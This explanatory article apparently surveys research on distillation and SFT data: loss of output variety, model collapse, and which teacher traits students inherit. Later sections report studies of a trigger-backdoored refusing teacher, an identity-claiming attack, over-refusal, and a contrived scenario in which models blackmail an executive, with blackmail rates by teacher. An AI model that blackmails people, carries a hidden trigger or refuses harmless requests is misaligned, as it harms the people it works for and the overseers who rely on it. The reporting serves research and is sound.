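The number of teachers could explain the difference at the SFT stage. QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1 wrote the Think completions, while the Instruct data came from more sources. Karouzos and colleagues conclude that developers who value variety should avoid relying on one or two teachers. But the two datasets also cover different tasks, and only the Think data contains reasoning. GPT-4.1 supplied many of the Instruct completions, so that data may have fewer distinct sources than it appears to. Instruct's training also started from the Think model after SFT, so the 38% loss of variety is what remained after the Instruct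 data had restored some. A direct test would hold the prompts and dataset size fixed and change only the number of teachers.

The written reasoning doesn't seem to cause the loss of variety. When Karouzos and colleagues stopped the Think models from reasoning before they answered, variety stayed almost the same on nearly every task, while accuracy on the school maths test GSM8K fell by 18%. SFT had changed which answers the models tend to give, whether or not they reason first.

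RL-Zero was trained with automatic rewards on the model's own completions, which resembles filtering without a teacher. The models kept 99% of the base model's variety on average when rewarded for following format constraints, and 88% when rewarded for passing code tests. This suggests that training with a verifier reduces variety less than training with a teacher does. But the comparison overstates the verifier's advantage, because the RL-Zero models improved less. They solved 50–61% of the GSM8K problems at the first attempt, compared with 93% for Think.

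None of these comparisons isolates the effect of filtering SFT data. To do that, a developer would need to train one student on completions selected by a judge and another on a random sample of the same teacher's completions to the same prompts, then compare how varied the students' answers are.

### When is less variety an improvement?

When a question has one right answer and many wrong ones, a model that makes fewer mistakes will score as less varied. Suppose a base model gives the right answer half the time and each of ten wrong answers 5% of the time. Two of its answers will differ 73% of the time. If a student model gives the right answer 90% of the time and each wrong answer 1% of the time, two of its answers will differ only 19% of the time, though it has lost no correct answers.

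Karouzos and colleagues estimated how much of the measured loss was of this kind. On six tasks with checkable answers they calculated embedding distance twice, for all completions and for correct ones only. If the second figure falls as well, the model has become narrower in how it gets things right. The results differed greatly by task:

| Task | Share of the loss that remained among correct completions |
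|---|---:|
| Following explicit constraints (IFEval) | 83% |
| Maths (three tests) | 57–64% |
| Basic Python problems (MBPP) | 38% |
| Python functions (HumanEval) | under 10% |

On HumanEval, over 90% of the apparent loss of variety came from removing programs that didn't work. On IFEval, where a prompt might ask for a story of under 100 words, most of the loss was real, with acceptable completions becoming more alike.

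Uniformity is a disadvantage even on tasks with right answers if a developer can try several times. On the first attempt, Think solved 87.7% of the HumanEval problems and Instruct 81.2%. With 16 attempts at each problem, Instruct solved 98.2% at least once and Think only 95.7%, because Think's extra attempts were too similar to its earlier ones. Majority voting, which takes the most common of several answers, improved the base model's GSM8K score by 24% but Think's by only 0.4%. Think was still far more accurate on a single try, which is what most users want.

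Uniformity also makes rejection sampling less effective. If a teacher uses only one method per problem, its 16 samples will be near-copies, whereas a more varied teacher might produce several different solutions. The uniform teacher is also less likely to find the answer to a hard problem. A developer may therefore want a reliable student for users and a more varied model for generating the next dataset.

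Voting helps least when the most common answer is wrong. On TruthfulQA, a test built around popular misconceptions, voting lowered every model's score.

The trade-off is harder to assess for creative and contested subjects. In story writing, Think and Instruct lost 63% of the base model's variety, yet a model judge preferred their stories to the base model's over 97% of the time. The judge, GPT-4.1-mini, belongs to the same family as one of Instruct's teachers, so preference leakage may have inflated Instruct's win rate. On prompts about disputed values, Think had lost 78% of the variety by the end of its training. Embedding distance can't show whether the missing completions expressed different opinions or only used different wording. A user who wants one clear answer might not mind either way, but across millions of users the narrowing could leave some views out.

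### Can more teachers or better selection restore variety?

A mixture of teachers can only add as much variety as the differences between them allow. If $s_w$ is the average similarity of two completions from the same teacher and $s_b$ that of two from different teachers, the average similarity in an equal mixture of $m$ teachers is

$$\frac{1}{m}s_w+\left(1-\frac{1}{m}\right)s_b$$

If $s_w$ is 0.85 and $s_b$ is 0.77, both within the ranges Jiang and colleagues found, one teacher gives an average distance of 0.15, two give 0.19 and four give 0.21. The distance never exceeds 0.23, however many similar teachers the developer adds. The second teacher adds the most, and after that a very unusual teacher would help more than another typical one.

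Developers can also select for variety from an existing pool. Spreading a selection over topics, as *CROWDSELECT* did, restores variety across prompts but leaves each completion in the teacher's usual style. Li, Li and colleagues, in *From Macro to Micro*, also tested selection on the completions. They had one teacher, a version of Llama 3.1, answer 117,000 prompts, then built datasets of 10,000, 20,000 and 30,000 records with different levels of variety. One method grouped texts by topic and another by model-assigned tags. The third chose records that covered more tokens of medium frequency, which carry much of a text's meaning.

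The token method worked best when applied to completions. Fitted lines suggest that going from the least to the most varied 10,000-record dataset raised the student's score by about 5 points, on a scale where 50 means equal to a student trained on a random 10,000. With 30,000 records, the gain was about 10 points. The same method lowered the score by about 5 points at the smallest dataset size when applied to prompts.

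This experiment measured the students' performance but not the variety of their completions. The teacher also served as the judge. Records with more distinct tokens may be longer, and model judges tend to score longer text higher, so some of the gain could reflect the judge's biases.

A different approach is to ask the teacher for variety. In *Verbalized Sampling*, Zhang and colleagues prompt a model to write several completions at once and state a probability for each. They reason that a model asked for one joke will give the most typical joke, while a model asked for a distribution of jokes will give a typical range. In creative writing, the method increased diversity by 1.6 to 2.1 times over an ordinary request and recovered about two-thirds of the base model's diversity. Training models on maths data generated this way also improved their performance.

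The stated probabilities may not be necessary. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) compared the method with simply asking for every answer to questions that have many. With up to 100 answers from GPT-4o, the simple request covered 92.8% of the possibilities, and also asking for probabilities in the same prompt reduced this to 87.2%. With a small Llama model, coverage was almost equal. Much of the benefit probably comes from writing the completions together, which lets the model avoid repeating itself.

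Schaeffer and colleagues got more varied metaphors from prompts that still asked for only one, such as a prompt telling the model it was a poet known for startling imagery. Under the best prompts, the most common idea's share of classifiable completions fell from 48% to about 35%. However, the number of distinct ideas did not rise significantly, and more completions could not be classified. The researchers didn't check quality, so a developer who generates data this way would still need a filter that doesn't simply favour the typical completions again.

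More varied data also doesn't guarantee that the student model's answers will be more varied. *PRISM* (2026), reviewing work on reasoning and code, notes that adding more solutions to each problem isn't enough if training collapses them into one dominant approach.

### What happens over repeated rounds?

When developers train a model on text from earlier models and then use it to write data for the next one, small errors can add up. Xie and Hu (2026), in *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures*, define model collapse as the degradation of generative models as successive models are trained on more and more AI-generated data. They list three sources of error: a finite sample never represents a distribution perfectly, a model may be unable to express the true distribution, and training may not find the best version the model could express.

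The first source is enough to cause collapse. Suppose a "model" is just a normal distribution, with a mean and a variance. In each round, the developer draws $n$ samples from the current model and fits the next one to them by maximum likelihood, the same principle as the SFT loss. The fitted variance measures spread around the samples' own mean, which always lies closer to the samples than the true mean does. On average it is too small:

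$$E[v_{t+1}\mid v_t]=\left(1-\frac{1}{n}\right)v_t$$

With 100 samples per round, each round keeps 99% of the variance on average, so $0.99^{100}$, or 37%, remains after 100 rounds. A few runs with unusually high variance pull that average up, so a typical run keeps less. The median is about 13%. With 10,000 samples per round, 99% would remain after 100 rounds.

Distinct ideas disappear in the same way. If a model copies the frequencies in a sample of $n$ completions, the chance that two of its completions differ is also multiplied by $1-1/n$ on average each round. An idea missing from one sample cannot return. Xie and Hu describe how a closed loop with no new human data ends with a single outcome, and the chance that a given outcome is the one left equals its starting probability. An odd phrase with a 2% share would have a 2% chance of becoming the only outcome by luck.

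Selection is much faster. Suppose the developer draws a very large sample, so that sampling error is negligible, but keeps only the better half on some scored dimension. The upper half of a normal distribution has a variance of

$$1-\frac{2}{\pi}\approx 0.36$$

times the original. One round of filtering therefore removes as much variance on that dimension as about 100 rounds of resampling with 100 samples. If the developer fits a new normal distribution each time and selects again, 13% is left after two rounds and 5% after three.

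The mean score rises by 0.80 standard deviations in the first round, but each later gain is only 60% of the previous one because the distribution has narrowed. The total gain therefore approaches 2.0 of the original standard deviations. Filtering also gradually narrows other qualities that correlate with the score. A quality with a correlation of 0.5 keeps 84% of its variance in the first round, while qualities unrelated to the score keep all of theirs.

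Sampling settings also make answers less varied. Xie and Hu point out that a low temperature removes rare events from the generated text, which then becomes the next training set. At a temperature of 0.6, for example, three tokens with probabilities of 60%, 30% and 10% are sampled roughly 73%, 23% and 4% of the time. A student trained on enough of this text would learn the sharper probabilities even if the developer accepted every completion.

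### Replacing, accumulating and checking data

The best-known evidence for collapse comes from Shumailov and colleagues (2024), who fine-tuned a series of language models, each on text generated by the previous one, and reported that the rare parts of the original distribution disappeared. Gerstgrasser and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, objected that new data is usually added to old data instead of replacing it. In their experiments, replacing the data in every round degraded the models, but adding each round's text to the original human data did not.

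The normal-distribution example shows why. Start with 100 real samples, and in each round add 100 from the latest model to the pile and refit to all of it. By round $t$ the pile holds $100t$ samples, and fitting the model multiplies the expected variance by

$$1-\frac{1}{100\,t^2}$$

The losses shrink so quickly that 98% of the variance remains no matter how many rounds follow. Selection also removes less variance. If each new batch is large and contains only the better half of the latest model's output, but all earlier data is kept, about 65% of the variance on the scored dimension remains in the long run. The mean keeps rising, though more and more slowly.

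Developers can also add fresh human data. If 10% of every 100-sample training set comes from the original distribution, the expected variance never falls below about 91% of its starting value. Real language models make errors that these examples leave out, so the exact percentages don't apply to them.

Dohmatob and colleagues (2024) replied in *Strong Model Collapse* that, in the regression problems they analysed, even a small fraction of synthetic data could stop larger training sets from improving the model. This is compatible with the earlier result because Gerstgrasser and colleagues asked whether errors stay bounded over many rounds, while Dohmatob and colleagues asked the stricter question of whether more data eventually removes them. Xie and Hu describe collapse as inevitable without real data and generally irreversible. That holds for closed loops, but a developer may still be able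 to recover by returning to older data or an earlier model.

Most of this work assumes that nobody checks the synthetic text. In *Beyond Model Collapse*, Feng and colleagues (2024) added a verifier that selects which synthetic examples to train on. Their theory gives conditions under which even an imperfect verifier prevents the loss of performance in simple classification problems. They also tested the idea on a mathematical task and on news summaries. They focused on accuracy, but a model can stay accurate while its completions become more alike.

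Ferbach and colleagues (2024) proved that if people or a reward model repeatedly choose the better samples, and each new model learns from those choices, the expected reward rises to its maximum. The theory assumes that each model fits its data very well. The result also implies a loss of variety, since eventually only the highest-scoring outputs remain. Mixing in real data at every round keeps the process stable. In their experiments, the loop also amplified the reward model's biases.

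Verifiers and preference judges have different effects over repeated rounds of filtering and training. A unit test accepts every working program, so it leaves the relative frequency of working methods unchanged, apart from sampling error. A judge that scores one good completion slightly higher than another will eventually eliminate the second, because small preferences compound from round to round.

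None of these theories matches actual fine-tuning exactly. Each new student normally starts from a base model trained mostly on human text, and Olmo 3's prompts include hundreds of thousands from real users. SFT datasets contain millions of records, so sampling error alone has little effect on common kinds of completion, though it can still remove rare ones. Few published recipes use more than a handful of rounds. The first worked example is therefore a poor guide to practice.

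The example of the better half is closer to practice, because developers do select completions, though their filters weigh several qualities and often use verifiers for maths and code. Accumulation is only partly realistic, since NVIDIA reuses older datasets but the Olmo 3 team replaced old completions with those of a newer teacher. That teacher was trained separately and did not descend from the old student, which breaks the closed loop that the theory assumes. If its developers had trained it on similar synthetic data, there would still be a loop, but it would be longer and harder to see.

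## Which visible habits does a student copy from its teacher?

A student copies many visible features of its teacher's completions, such as their length, phrasing and layout. It may even give the teacher's name as its own. Other traits are harder to predict. A student's measured social bias can fall after training on text from a more biased teacher, and the student may hardly pick up the teacher's refusals if few training prompts trigger them.

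### Length, bias and toxicity

*LLM See, LLM Do* (Shimabucoro, Ruder and colleagues, 2024) introduces a toolkit of more than 26 measurements for comparing a model before and after fine-tuning. Some describe features of the text, such as its length, reading difficulty and variety of vocabulary. Others cover social bias, toxicity (abusive or hateful language) and calibration, which is how well a model's confidence matches its accuracy.

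The researchers had two teachers, Llama 2 7B and Mixtral 8x7B, answer the 52,000 Alpaca prompts. They then fine-tuned both models and Llama 2 13B on each teacher's completions. In two of the six pairings, a model trained on its own text, which helps separate the effect of a new teacher from the effect of fine-tuning itself.

Length changed most. Before training, Llama 2 7B averaged 196 tokens per completion and Mixtral 148. Each more than doubled its average after training on the other's text, whereas the models trained on their own text wrote slightly less. Llama therefore moved away from Mixtral's original average instead of towards it. Mixtral may have written longer completions for the Alpaca prompts than for the test prompts, in which case its average on one set was a poor guide to how long its student's completions would be on the other.

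Social bias was even less predictable. On StereoSet, a test of stereotyped associations where 50 is the ideal score, the student, Llama 2 13B, scored 69.1 for gender before training and 63.7 after. It ended up less stereotyped than its teacher, Llama 2 7B, which scored 66.1. But the student's disability bias score on another test, BBQ, rose from 7.7% to 13.9%.

Toxicity rose by at least 8% in five of the six pairings and by 40% in the worst, although the Alpaca prompts are harmless. Shimabucoro and colleagues point to earlier work suggesting that fine-tuning on ordinary helpful data undoes some of a model's safety training. If so, toxicity rose because the students lost some of that training, not because they copied the teacher.

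General benchmarks barely reflected these changes. With Mixtral as its teacher, Llama 2 7B more than doubled the length of its completions, but its average on seven reasoning tests rose only from 60.0 to 61.6.

A student can also acquire some of its teacher's preferences for judging text. After training on Mixtral's text, Llama 2 7B agreed with people 4.6 percentage points more often when comparing pairs of completions. It also chose the longer completion 3.5 points more often, and completions from Mixtral-based models 2.3 points more often. Training Mixtral on Llama's text reduced its agreement with people by 9.9 points. The choice of student still mattered more than the choice of teacher, so one round of fine-tuning did not replace a model's preferences with its teacher's.

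### Can selection steer a habit?

If students respond to visible features of their data, a developer can try to choose those features. For each prompt, Shimabucoro and colleagues used rejection sampling to keep the completion that scored best on a single measure, such as length. They took the candidates either from Llama 2 7B alone or from five different models. They trained students on the selected completions and, for comparison, on completions picked at random from the same candidates.

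Each cell below gives the student's score before training, after training on randomly chosen completions, and after training on selected completions. Higher vocabulary scores and lower toxicity scores are better. Toxicity is the expected score of the most toxic of 25 completions.

| Student, source of completions | Average tokens | Variety of vocabulary | Toxicity |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Llama 2 7B, one model | 196 → 184 → 211 | 56.4 → 63.1 → 72.9 | 71.7 → 68.1 → 50.7 |
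| Mixtral, one model | 148 → 290 → 313 | 55.5 → 67.7 → 79.4 | 65.2 → 70.3 → 43.2 |
| Llama 2 7B, five models | 196 → 344 → 326 | 56.4 → 53.8 → 60.9 | 71.7 → 70.5 → 42.7 |
| Mixtral, five models | 148 → 303 → 321 | 55.5 → 55.9 → 64.2 | 65.2 → 72.6 → 42.5 |

Most of the extra length in the students' responses came from the change of teacher, and selection added little. The paper's headline gain in length, 116%, comes from the last row, but training on random picks already lengthened Mixtral's responses from 148 tokens to 303, about 90% of that gain. In the third row, the student trained on data selected for length wrote shorter responses than the one trained on random picks.

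Selection had a much larger effect on toxicity, with scores 17 to 30 points lower than those from random picks, probably because the candidates differed widely. About a fifth of the training prompts for this test were toxic, and a model may continue such a prompt abusively in one sample and politely in the next. Vocabulary also improved over the random baseline in every row, by 7 to 12 points.

Selecting training data to change one trait of a student model can also change others. In one published example, the less toxic student declined to continue an insulting rant and asked for respectful dialogue. A developer who selects for low toxicity might therefore get a model that refuses more often. The researchers acknowledged that they did not monitor such side effects.

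### Refusals

Refusals are easy to spot in a dataset because most use a few stock phrases. How well the student picks them up from the teacher depends on how often the training prompts trigger them and on the distillation method.

*Selective Transfer through Sequence Distillation* (2026) describes teachers with a backdoor, a hidden rule that made them refuse any prompt containing a certain trigger. The teachers followed the rule almost perfectly, but students trained on their sampled text inherited little of it. Students trained on the teachers' token probabilities could inherit much more.

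A likely reason is that low-probability outputs rarely show up in sampled text. Suppose a teacher has a 1% probability of starting a completion with "Sorry". Only about one in 100 sampled completions will start that way, and a filter for helpfulness would probably reject it. A student trained to match the teacher's probabilities is instead trained on that 1% figure at the start of every completion. If a rule takes effect only after a rare trigger, sampled text may contain no examples of it.

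A student doesn't always copy its teacher's habit of refusing harmless requests. *SafeSteer* (2026) altered a teacher to give a steady refusal signal, and the teacher then refused almost all of 805 harmless instructions. Students trained from it with a form of on-policy distillation, which uses text written by the student, did not become over-cautious on the same instructions. Ordinary SFT on that teacher's completions to harmless prompts would almost certainly have made them over-cautious, because nearly every completion would have been a refusal.

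### Social bias

A bias can be visible in a whole dataset but not in any one record. There is nothing wrong with one biography of a male architect, but a student may learn something false from a thousand biographies of architects if nearly all are about men.

Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding and Mitigating Bias Inheritance in LLM-based Data Augmentation on Downstream Tasks*, mixed real text with synthetic text, which made up 5% to 50% of the training set. They prompted the generating model to produce text with six kinds of bias, from open comparisons between groups to subtle cues such as names. They then fine-tuned the main model, Llama 3.1 8B, on the mixture and tested it on tasks such as working out a person's profession from a biography.

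The added text made the model more accurate on men's biographies and less accurate on women's, at every proportion and for every kind of bias. Recommended salaries rose for both sexes, but more for men. The harm grew over repeated rounds of training and eventually affected the majority groups too.

Some of the synthetic text came from neutral prompts that neither asked for bias nor balanced the sexes. This text produced the largest disparities in hiring recommendations. A filter that checks one record at a time would have had no grounds for rejecting any of it.

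Small amounts of culturally biased text, 10–20% of the training set, improved performance on tasks only loosely related to the bias, such as detecting hate speech. But even small amounts hurt performance on tasks where the bias directly affected the answer, such as detecting misogyny.

We can learn more from these experiments about biased data than about teachers, because Li and colleagues mostly trained models on text those same models had written, and deliberately requested most of the bias. An ordinary teacher may have a different effect. In *Hidden Threat in Synthetic Data* (2026), fine-tuning on text from an unaltered teacher consistently lowered the student's measured bias.

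### Why do models give another model's name?

*Just Ask* (2026) tested 41 models, 11 of which claimed to come from another developer. Five named OpenAI, four named DeepSeek and four named Anthropic, with some naming more than one. At least one model from the Allen Institute, which filtered such claims out of Olmo 3's training data, named OpenAI.

If a developer trains a model on another company's completions and forgets to remove the teacher's name, the student learns to repeat it. A model can also learn a false name during pretraining, because web pages contain many conversations in which an assistant introduces itself as ChatGPT or Claude. Even so, many people treat a false name as a sign of distillation. The newsletter post *GLM-5.2 Is The New Best Open Model*, for instance, lists the model's tendency to identify as Claude among its evidence that GLM-5.2 was distilled from Claude.

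Lee, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Quantification of Large Language Model Distillation*, tried to separate models by how easily an automated attack could make them claim another identity. The attack rewrote its prompts repeatedly and kept the ones that worked. These are the shares of attempts in which a model claimed to be another known model:

| Model | Base | Trained as an assistant |
|---|---:|---:|
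| Qwen 2.5 7B | 20.8% | 0.1% |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 17.1% | 0.0% |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 21.1% | 0.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 16.0% | 6.9% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 28.8% | 8.2% |

Lee and colleagues interpret this as a higher degree of distillation in base models. Web text is at least as good an explanation, since base models have not yet had the fine-tuning where most distillation between companies happens. The attack prompts also suggested some of the claims. DeepSeek-V3 made a false claim in 25% of attempts, but in only 7% if the count excludes prompts with identity-related words.

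The clearest evidence on the cause comes from a LessWrong post of July 2026, *model self identification could be subliminally transferred*. The researchers collected completions to 1,000 everyday prompts from several teachers and removed every record that mentioned a model or an AI company. They fine-tuned open models on the rest, then asked each model 22 questions about its identity, repeating each question eight times.

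The base version of Olmo 3 32B called itself GPT in 25.6% of its completions. After fine-tuning on completions written by people, it did so in 45.5%. The fine-tuning added no model-written text, so the increase did not come from distillation. Part of the increase came from the model becoming more likely to name any model at all.

The name a student gave itself also depended on its teacher. After training on GPT-4o's completions, the share of answers in which the student called itself GPT rose to 70.5%. After training on Claude Sonnet 4's completions, the student named Claude in 52.8% of its answers, compared with 2.8% after training on human text. Since the training records contained no names, the base model must already have linked each style to a name. Olmo 3's pretraining data mentions ChatGPT 62.8 million times. The students also tended to name older, better-known models from the teacher's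 family, as expected if the names came from the web.

To test how much style mattered, the researchers had another model rewrite Claude's completions in the broken English of a cartoon caveman, without formatting. This removed nearly all the effect in two of the three students. In the third, DeepSeek-V3.1, 28 of the original 66 percentage points remained, so the content may have mattered as well. The researchers ran each experiment only once, so small differences between models could be due to chance.

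A student can adopt its teacher's name without adopting the teacher's character. A Qwen student that called itself Claude in 40.3% of completions kept its own positions on Chinese politics. *does distilling claude carry the persona with it*, another post from July 2026, found a similar pattern in Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot. Kimi called itself Claude in four of ten runs, but it used one of Claude's characteristic phrases, a promise to be direct or honest "with you", in 11% of completions, compared with 88% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. Kimi used em dashes in 95% of completions, while Claude used none in the same scenarios.

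Three days later the false claims had disappeared from Kimi's completions, probably because Moonshot had changed how it served the model. A developer can therefore suppress a false name without retraining on different data, so the absence of such claims is also weak evidence.

The weight of a false claim depends on how much more often distilled models make it. If $D$ means that a developer trained on another model's completions and $C$ means that its model claims the other's name, then

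$$\frac{P(D\mid C)}{P(\text{not }D\mid C)}=\frac{P(D)}{P(\text{not }D)}\times\frac{P(C\mid D)}{P(C\mid \text{not }D)}$$

Suppose 40% of distilled models would make the claim and 25% of other models would. Someone who initially saw a 50% chance that a model was distilled should raise that estimate only to 62% after seeing the model make the claim.

More specific habits can be stronger evidence of copying. *When Agents Look the Same* (2026) compared how models use tools, including steps that a task doesn't require. Kimi K2, an earlier Moonshot model, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 both tended to verify email addresses unnecessarily, and GPT-5 did not. Two developers working independently are less likely to produce models that share a pointless habit than a useful one, though both models could have learned it from a common source.

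A controlled comparison is better still. Chen and Du (2026), in *Poster*, trained one set of models on a teacher's reasoning and another set only on reference answers. They then measured how well a suspect model predicted the teacher's text and checked which set it resembled. Their preliminary test identified every distilled model at a 2% significance level, but it covered only one teacher and one type of student.

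Even a correct name may be weak evidence that a model knows what it is. Variengien (2026), in *LLMs don't know who they are*, found that leading models identify their family but not their version, and suggested that they may rely on pretraining text about earlier models.

### OpenAI's goblins

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traces a verbal habit through several generations of models. After GPT-5.1 launched in November 2025, users complained that it was overfamiliar. A safety researcher who had noticed some odd creature metaphors asked for the investigation to include them. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% since the launch and use of "gremlin" by 52%, but the words were still rare enough that nobody was alarmed.

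Mentions of goblins increased again with GPT-5.4, and this time OpenAI found that they were concentrated in one of the personalities ChatGPT users could choose. That personality, called Nerdy, came with an instruction to be playful and to enjoy the world's strangeness. Nerdy produced 2.5% of all ChatGPT completions but 66.7% of all mentions of goblins, which is about 78 times as many mentions per completion as in the rest of ChatGPT.

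The instruction could explain some of this, but not why the words became more common from one model to the next. OpenAI used Codex, its coding agent, to compare completions from reinforcement learning that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with completions to the same task that did not. The reward meant to encourage the Nerdy personality tended to score those with either word higher in 76.2% of the datasets that the company audited. This figure doesn't measure how much higher the scores were.

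OpenAI then tracked how often the words appeared during training, with and without the Nerdy instruction. Their frequency rose by nearly the same proportion in both cases, although the reward applied only when the instruction was present. The absolute increases could still have differed greatly. For example, a rise from 4% to 8% with the instruction would be proportionally the same as a rise from 0.05% to 0.1% without it.

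The company attributes the habit to a feedback loop. Training rewards a playful style, and some of the rewarded completions contain a creature word. The model then uses the word more often, and its completions go into later SFT data, which makes the word more likely still. Reusing rewarded text therefore filters the data again in favour of the same word. A search of GPT-5.5's SFT data found many records containing "goblin" and "gremlin". It also found that "raccoon", "troll", "ogre" and "pigeon" were similar verbal habits, but that most uses of "frog" were justified.

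OpenAI withdrew the Nerdy personality in mid-March 2026, removed the reward and filtered out training records containing creature words. These measures came too late for GPT-5.5, which had started training before the company found the cause. GPT-5.5 never offered the Nerdy personality, but it used the words more than GPT-5.4 did. When employees noticed them in Codex, OpenAI added an instruction telling the model to avoid them. Engadget's *ChatGPT developed a goblin obsession after OpenAI tried to make it nerdy* reports that users found the instruction before the company had explained it, and quotes the academic Ethan Mollick's guess that the model would otherwise mention goblins a lot.

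OpenAI measured the concentration in Nerdy completions, the reward's preference and the presence of the words in SFT data, but it inferred how the habit spread. The habit rose in parallel with and without the instruction, which suggests that reinforcement learning spread it from one kind of completion to the other. This is plausible because the same parameters produce both kinds. Reused completions may have added to the spread, but OpenAI published no estimate of how much. The blog post *how an rl glitch accidentally transforms into internet culture* notes that OpenAI's account also omits the absolute rates and any breakdown between the instruction, the reward and the SFT data.

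GPT-5.5's increase doesn't establish the effect of reused completions, since its training could have included both the reward and the contaminated records. A later fall in goblin mentions wouldn't establish it either, because OpenAI removed both at the same time. To isolate that effect, the company would have to train two copies of a model with the same rewards and leave the creature records out of the SFT data for only one.

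## Does removing the examples that show a trait stop it from passing on?

Deleting the examples that visibly show a trait often doesn't stop the student model from picking it up. In two sets of experiments, deleting the most suspicious prompts changed almost nothing, while keeping the prompts but replacing the completions with another teacher's removed most of the trait. Filters work better when a separate, recognisable part of the data causes the problem. Some traits don't pass on at all. When a company trained a model on finance solutions from a teacher that censors Chinese politics, the student showed no sign of the censorship.

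### How much of a model's behaviour comes from SFT?

Inherited traits matter more if they persist through later training, and in Google's Gemini models they mostly do, according to *SFT Drives Gemini’s Safety Properties*, a June 2026 research update from Google DeepMind. The researchers put the base models of Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash through only the SFT stage of Gemini's training, then compared them with the production versions, which had also gone through later stages such as reinforcement learning.

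Some tests measured how often a model made the wrong choice in an ethical dilemma, refused a harmless request or gave an unsafe answer to a harmful one. In another, the model had to speed up a program, and a judge checked whether it cheated. The researchers also collected completions to 50,000 anonymised prompts from real users and had a judge look for unwanted behaviour. The SFT-only models and the production versions scored about the same on all of these tests.

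Google DeepMind concluded that pretraining and SFT together cause most of the safety-relevant traits it tested in Gemini, but warned that this may not hold for other model families or later versions. The comparison can't show how much each stage contributes, because every model in it had been through both. One reader of the post suggested that Google's reinforcement learning for safety may be weak, or that the tests missed the behaviours it changes. If it is weak, inherited traits might fade more in models from a company with stronger methods.

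### Same prompts, different teachers

If SFT gives a model many of its traits, removing bad examples from the SFT data is an obvious remedy. In a follow-up on 14 June 2026, Google DeepMind reported that such filters often work surprisingly poorly, and tried to find out why. The researchers studied three traits that Gemini 3 Flash has after SFT and Olmo 3 lacks:

- negative emotion, which a judge rates from 0 to 10 after the researchers repeatedly tell the model that it is wrong
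- date confusion, in which a model asked to summarise documents from 2026 doubts that it is really 2026
- blackmail, in a contrived scenario where a model handling a company's email can threaten to reveal an executive's affair

The experiment trained four copies of Gemini 3 Flash's base model on the same 10,000 random prompts from Olmo 3's SFT data, each with a different set of completions. One set was Olmo 3's original completions, written by QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1. Gemini 3.1 Pro, Kimi K2.5 and GLM 5.1 each wrote one of the other three. Only the completions differed, so any large difference between the copies had to come from them.

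Blackmail and date confusion appeared after training on Gemini's completions but not after training on Olmo's. The results for Kimi and GLM were similar, in that students tended to show more of a trait if their teacher did. But students expressed less doubt about the date than their teachers and blackmailed more often, so a teacher's score on such a test is only a rough guide to its student's.

Negative emotion fell when the researchers replaced Gemini's usual SFT prompts with Olmo's, and then stayed at about the same level whichever teacher model wrote the completions. Gemini's prompts may leave the right behaviour unclear, or they may draw frustrated completions that Olmo's prompts don't. The base model seems to matter too, since after training on Olmo's data, Olmo's base model showed much less negative emotion than Gemini's.

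A weakness of the blackmail comparison is that Olmo 3 may avoid blackmail only because it isn't capable enough. A judge that read Olmo's reasoning found that the model almost never noticed the opportunity. This doesn't fully explain the low blackmail rate of the Gemini student trained on Olmo's data. That student noticed the opportunity slightly less often than the other Gemini students, but it was also the least likely to act on it after noticing.

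### Deleting prompts or changing their completions

To find out which completions carried the traits, the researchers first mixed Gemini's and Olmo's at random. If a trait grew steadily with the share $f$ of prompts that had Gemini completions, the student's score would be

$$s(f)=(1-f)\,s_{\text{Olmo}}+f\,s_{\text{Gemini}}$$

where $s_{\text{Olmo}}$ and $s_{\text{Gemini}}$ are the scores of students trained entirely on one set. Date confusion followed this line closely. Blackmail rose faster, so a smaller share of Gemini's completions was enough to produce it, though its scores were also noisier. Neither trait seemed to switch on all at once.

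They then chose prompts by content. A judge flagged 734 prompts where Gemini's or Olmo's completion mentioned a date, and 540 where either completion involved roleplay. For each group the researchers trained four students, changing what happened to the flagged prompts and who answered the rest. The results for date confusion with the date prompts, and for blackmail with the roleplay prompts, had the same pattern:

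| Flagged prompts | All other prompts | Trait in the student |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini's completions | Olmo's completions | Present |
| Deleted | Olmo's completions | Largely absent |
| Olmo's completions | Gemini's completions | Largely absent |
| Deleted | Gemini's completions | Present |

The last row shows ordinary filtering, which had almost no effect. But keeping the same 5–7% of prompts in the dataset with Olmo's completions could remove the trait.

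A simple calculation shows how both results can be true. Suppose that the rest of the dataset leads the student to show a trait at a rate $r_0$, with as much influence as $m$ relevant examples. If the dataset also contains $n$ examples that bear directly on the trait and show it at a rate $r_1$, the student's rate is roughly the weighted average

$$\hat r=\frac{m\,r_0+n\,r_1}{m+n}$$

Let $m$ be 100, $n$ be 400 and $r_0$ be 40%. If half of the 400 direct examples show the trait, the student's rate is 48%. Deleting all 400 leaves 40%, because the rest of the data still implies that rate. Replacing them with 400 examples that never show the trait lowers the rate to 8%. Real training is far more complicated, but there too deletion removes evidence for the trait without adding evidence against it.

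Replacement has its own drawbacks. The new completions may carry their teacher's unwanted traits, and the developer has to know which prompts matter. That isn't always obvious, since few people would look for the source of blackmail in harmless roleplay. Google DeepMind's explanation is that Gemini readily takes on roles, and that a student that learns to do the same is more likely to act out the blackmail scenario.

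Roleplay can't be the whole explanation, however, because almost every group of prompts the researchers tried affected blackmail. One group was 89 prompts from WildGuardMix, a safety dataset, that Gemini or Olmo had refused to answer. Using Gemini's completions for these prompts, less than 1% of the data, and Olmo's for the rest increased blackmail. Only the date prompts affected date confusion. Blackmail may have many sources in Gemini's text, or the noisier blackmail scores may have made some of these effects look larger than they were.

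### A replication with open models

A later replication used open-weight models. The researcher had several teachers answer 20,000 prompts drawn in the same proportions as Olmo 3's SFT data, then fine-tuned students from other model families on the answers. Using different families largely ruled out subliminal learning, which rarely occurs unless teacher and student share a base model.

Google's Gemma 4 31B served as the teacher for blackmail, since it blackmailed almost every time in a version of the scenario that gave it a goal in conflict with the company's. The main student was Nemotron 3 Super, which NVIDIA had already trained as an assistant. A judge flagged 844 of the 20,000 prompts as roleplay, and the researcher tried both deleting them and replacing Gemma's completions with ones from Qwen3.5-9B:

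| Nemotron's training | Blackmail rate |
|---|---:|
| No further training | 4.7% |
| All of Gemma's completions | 25.8% |
| Roleplay prompts deleted | 26.2% |
| Roleplay completions replaced | 8.7% |

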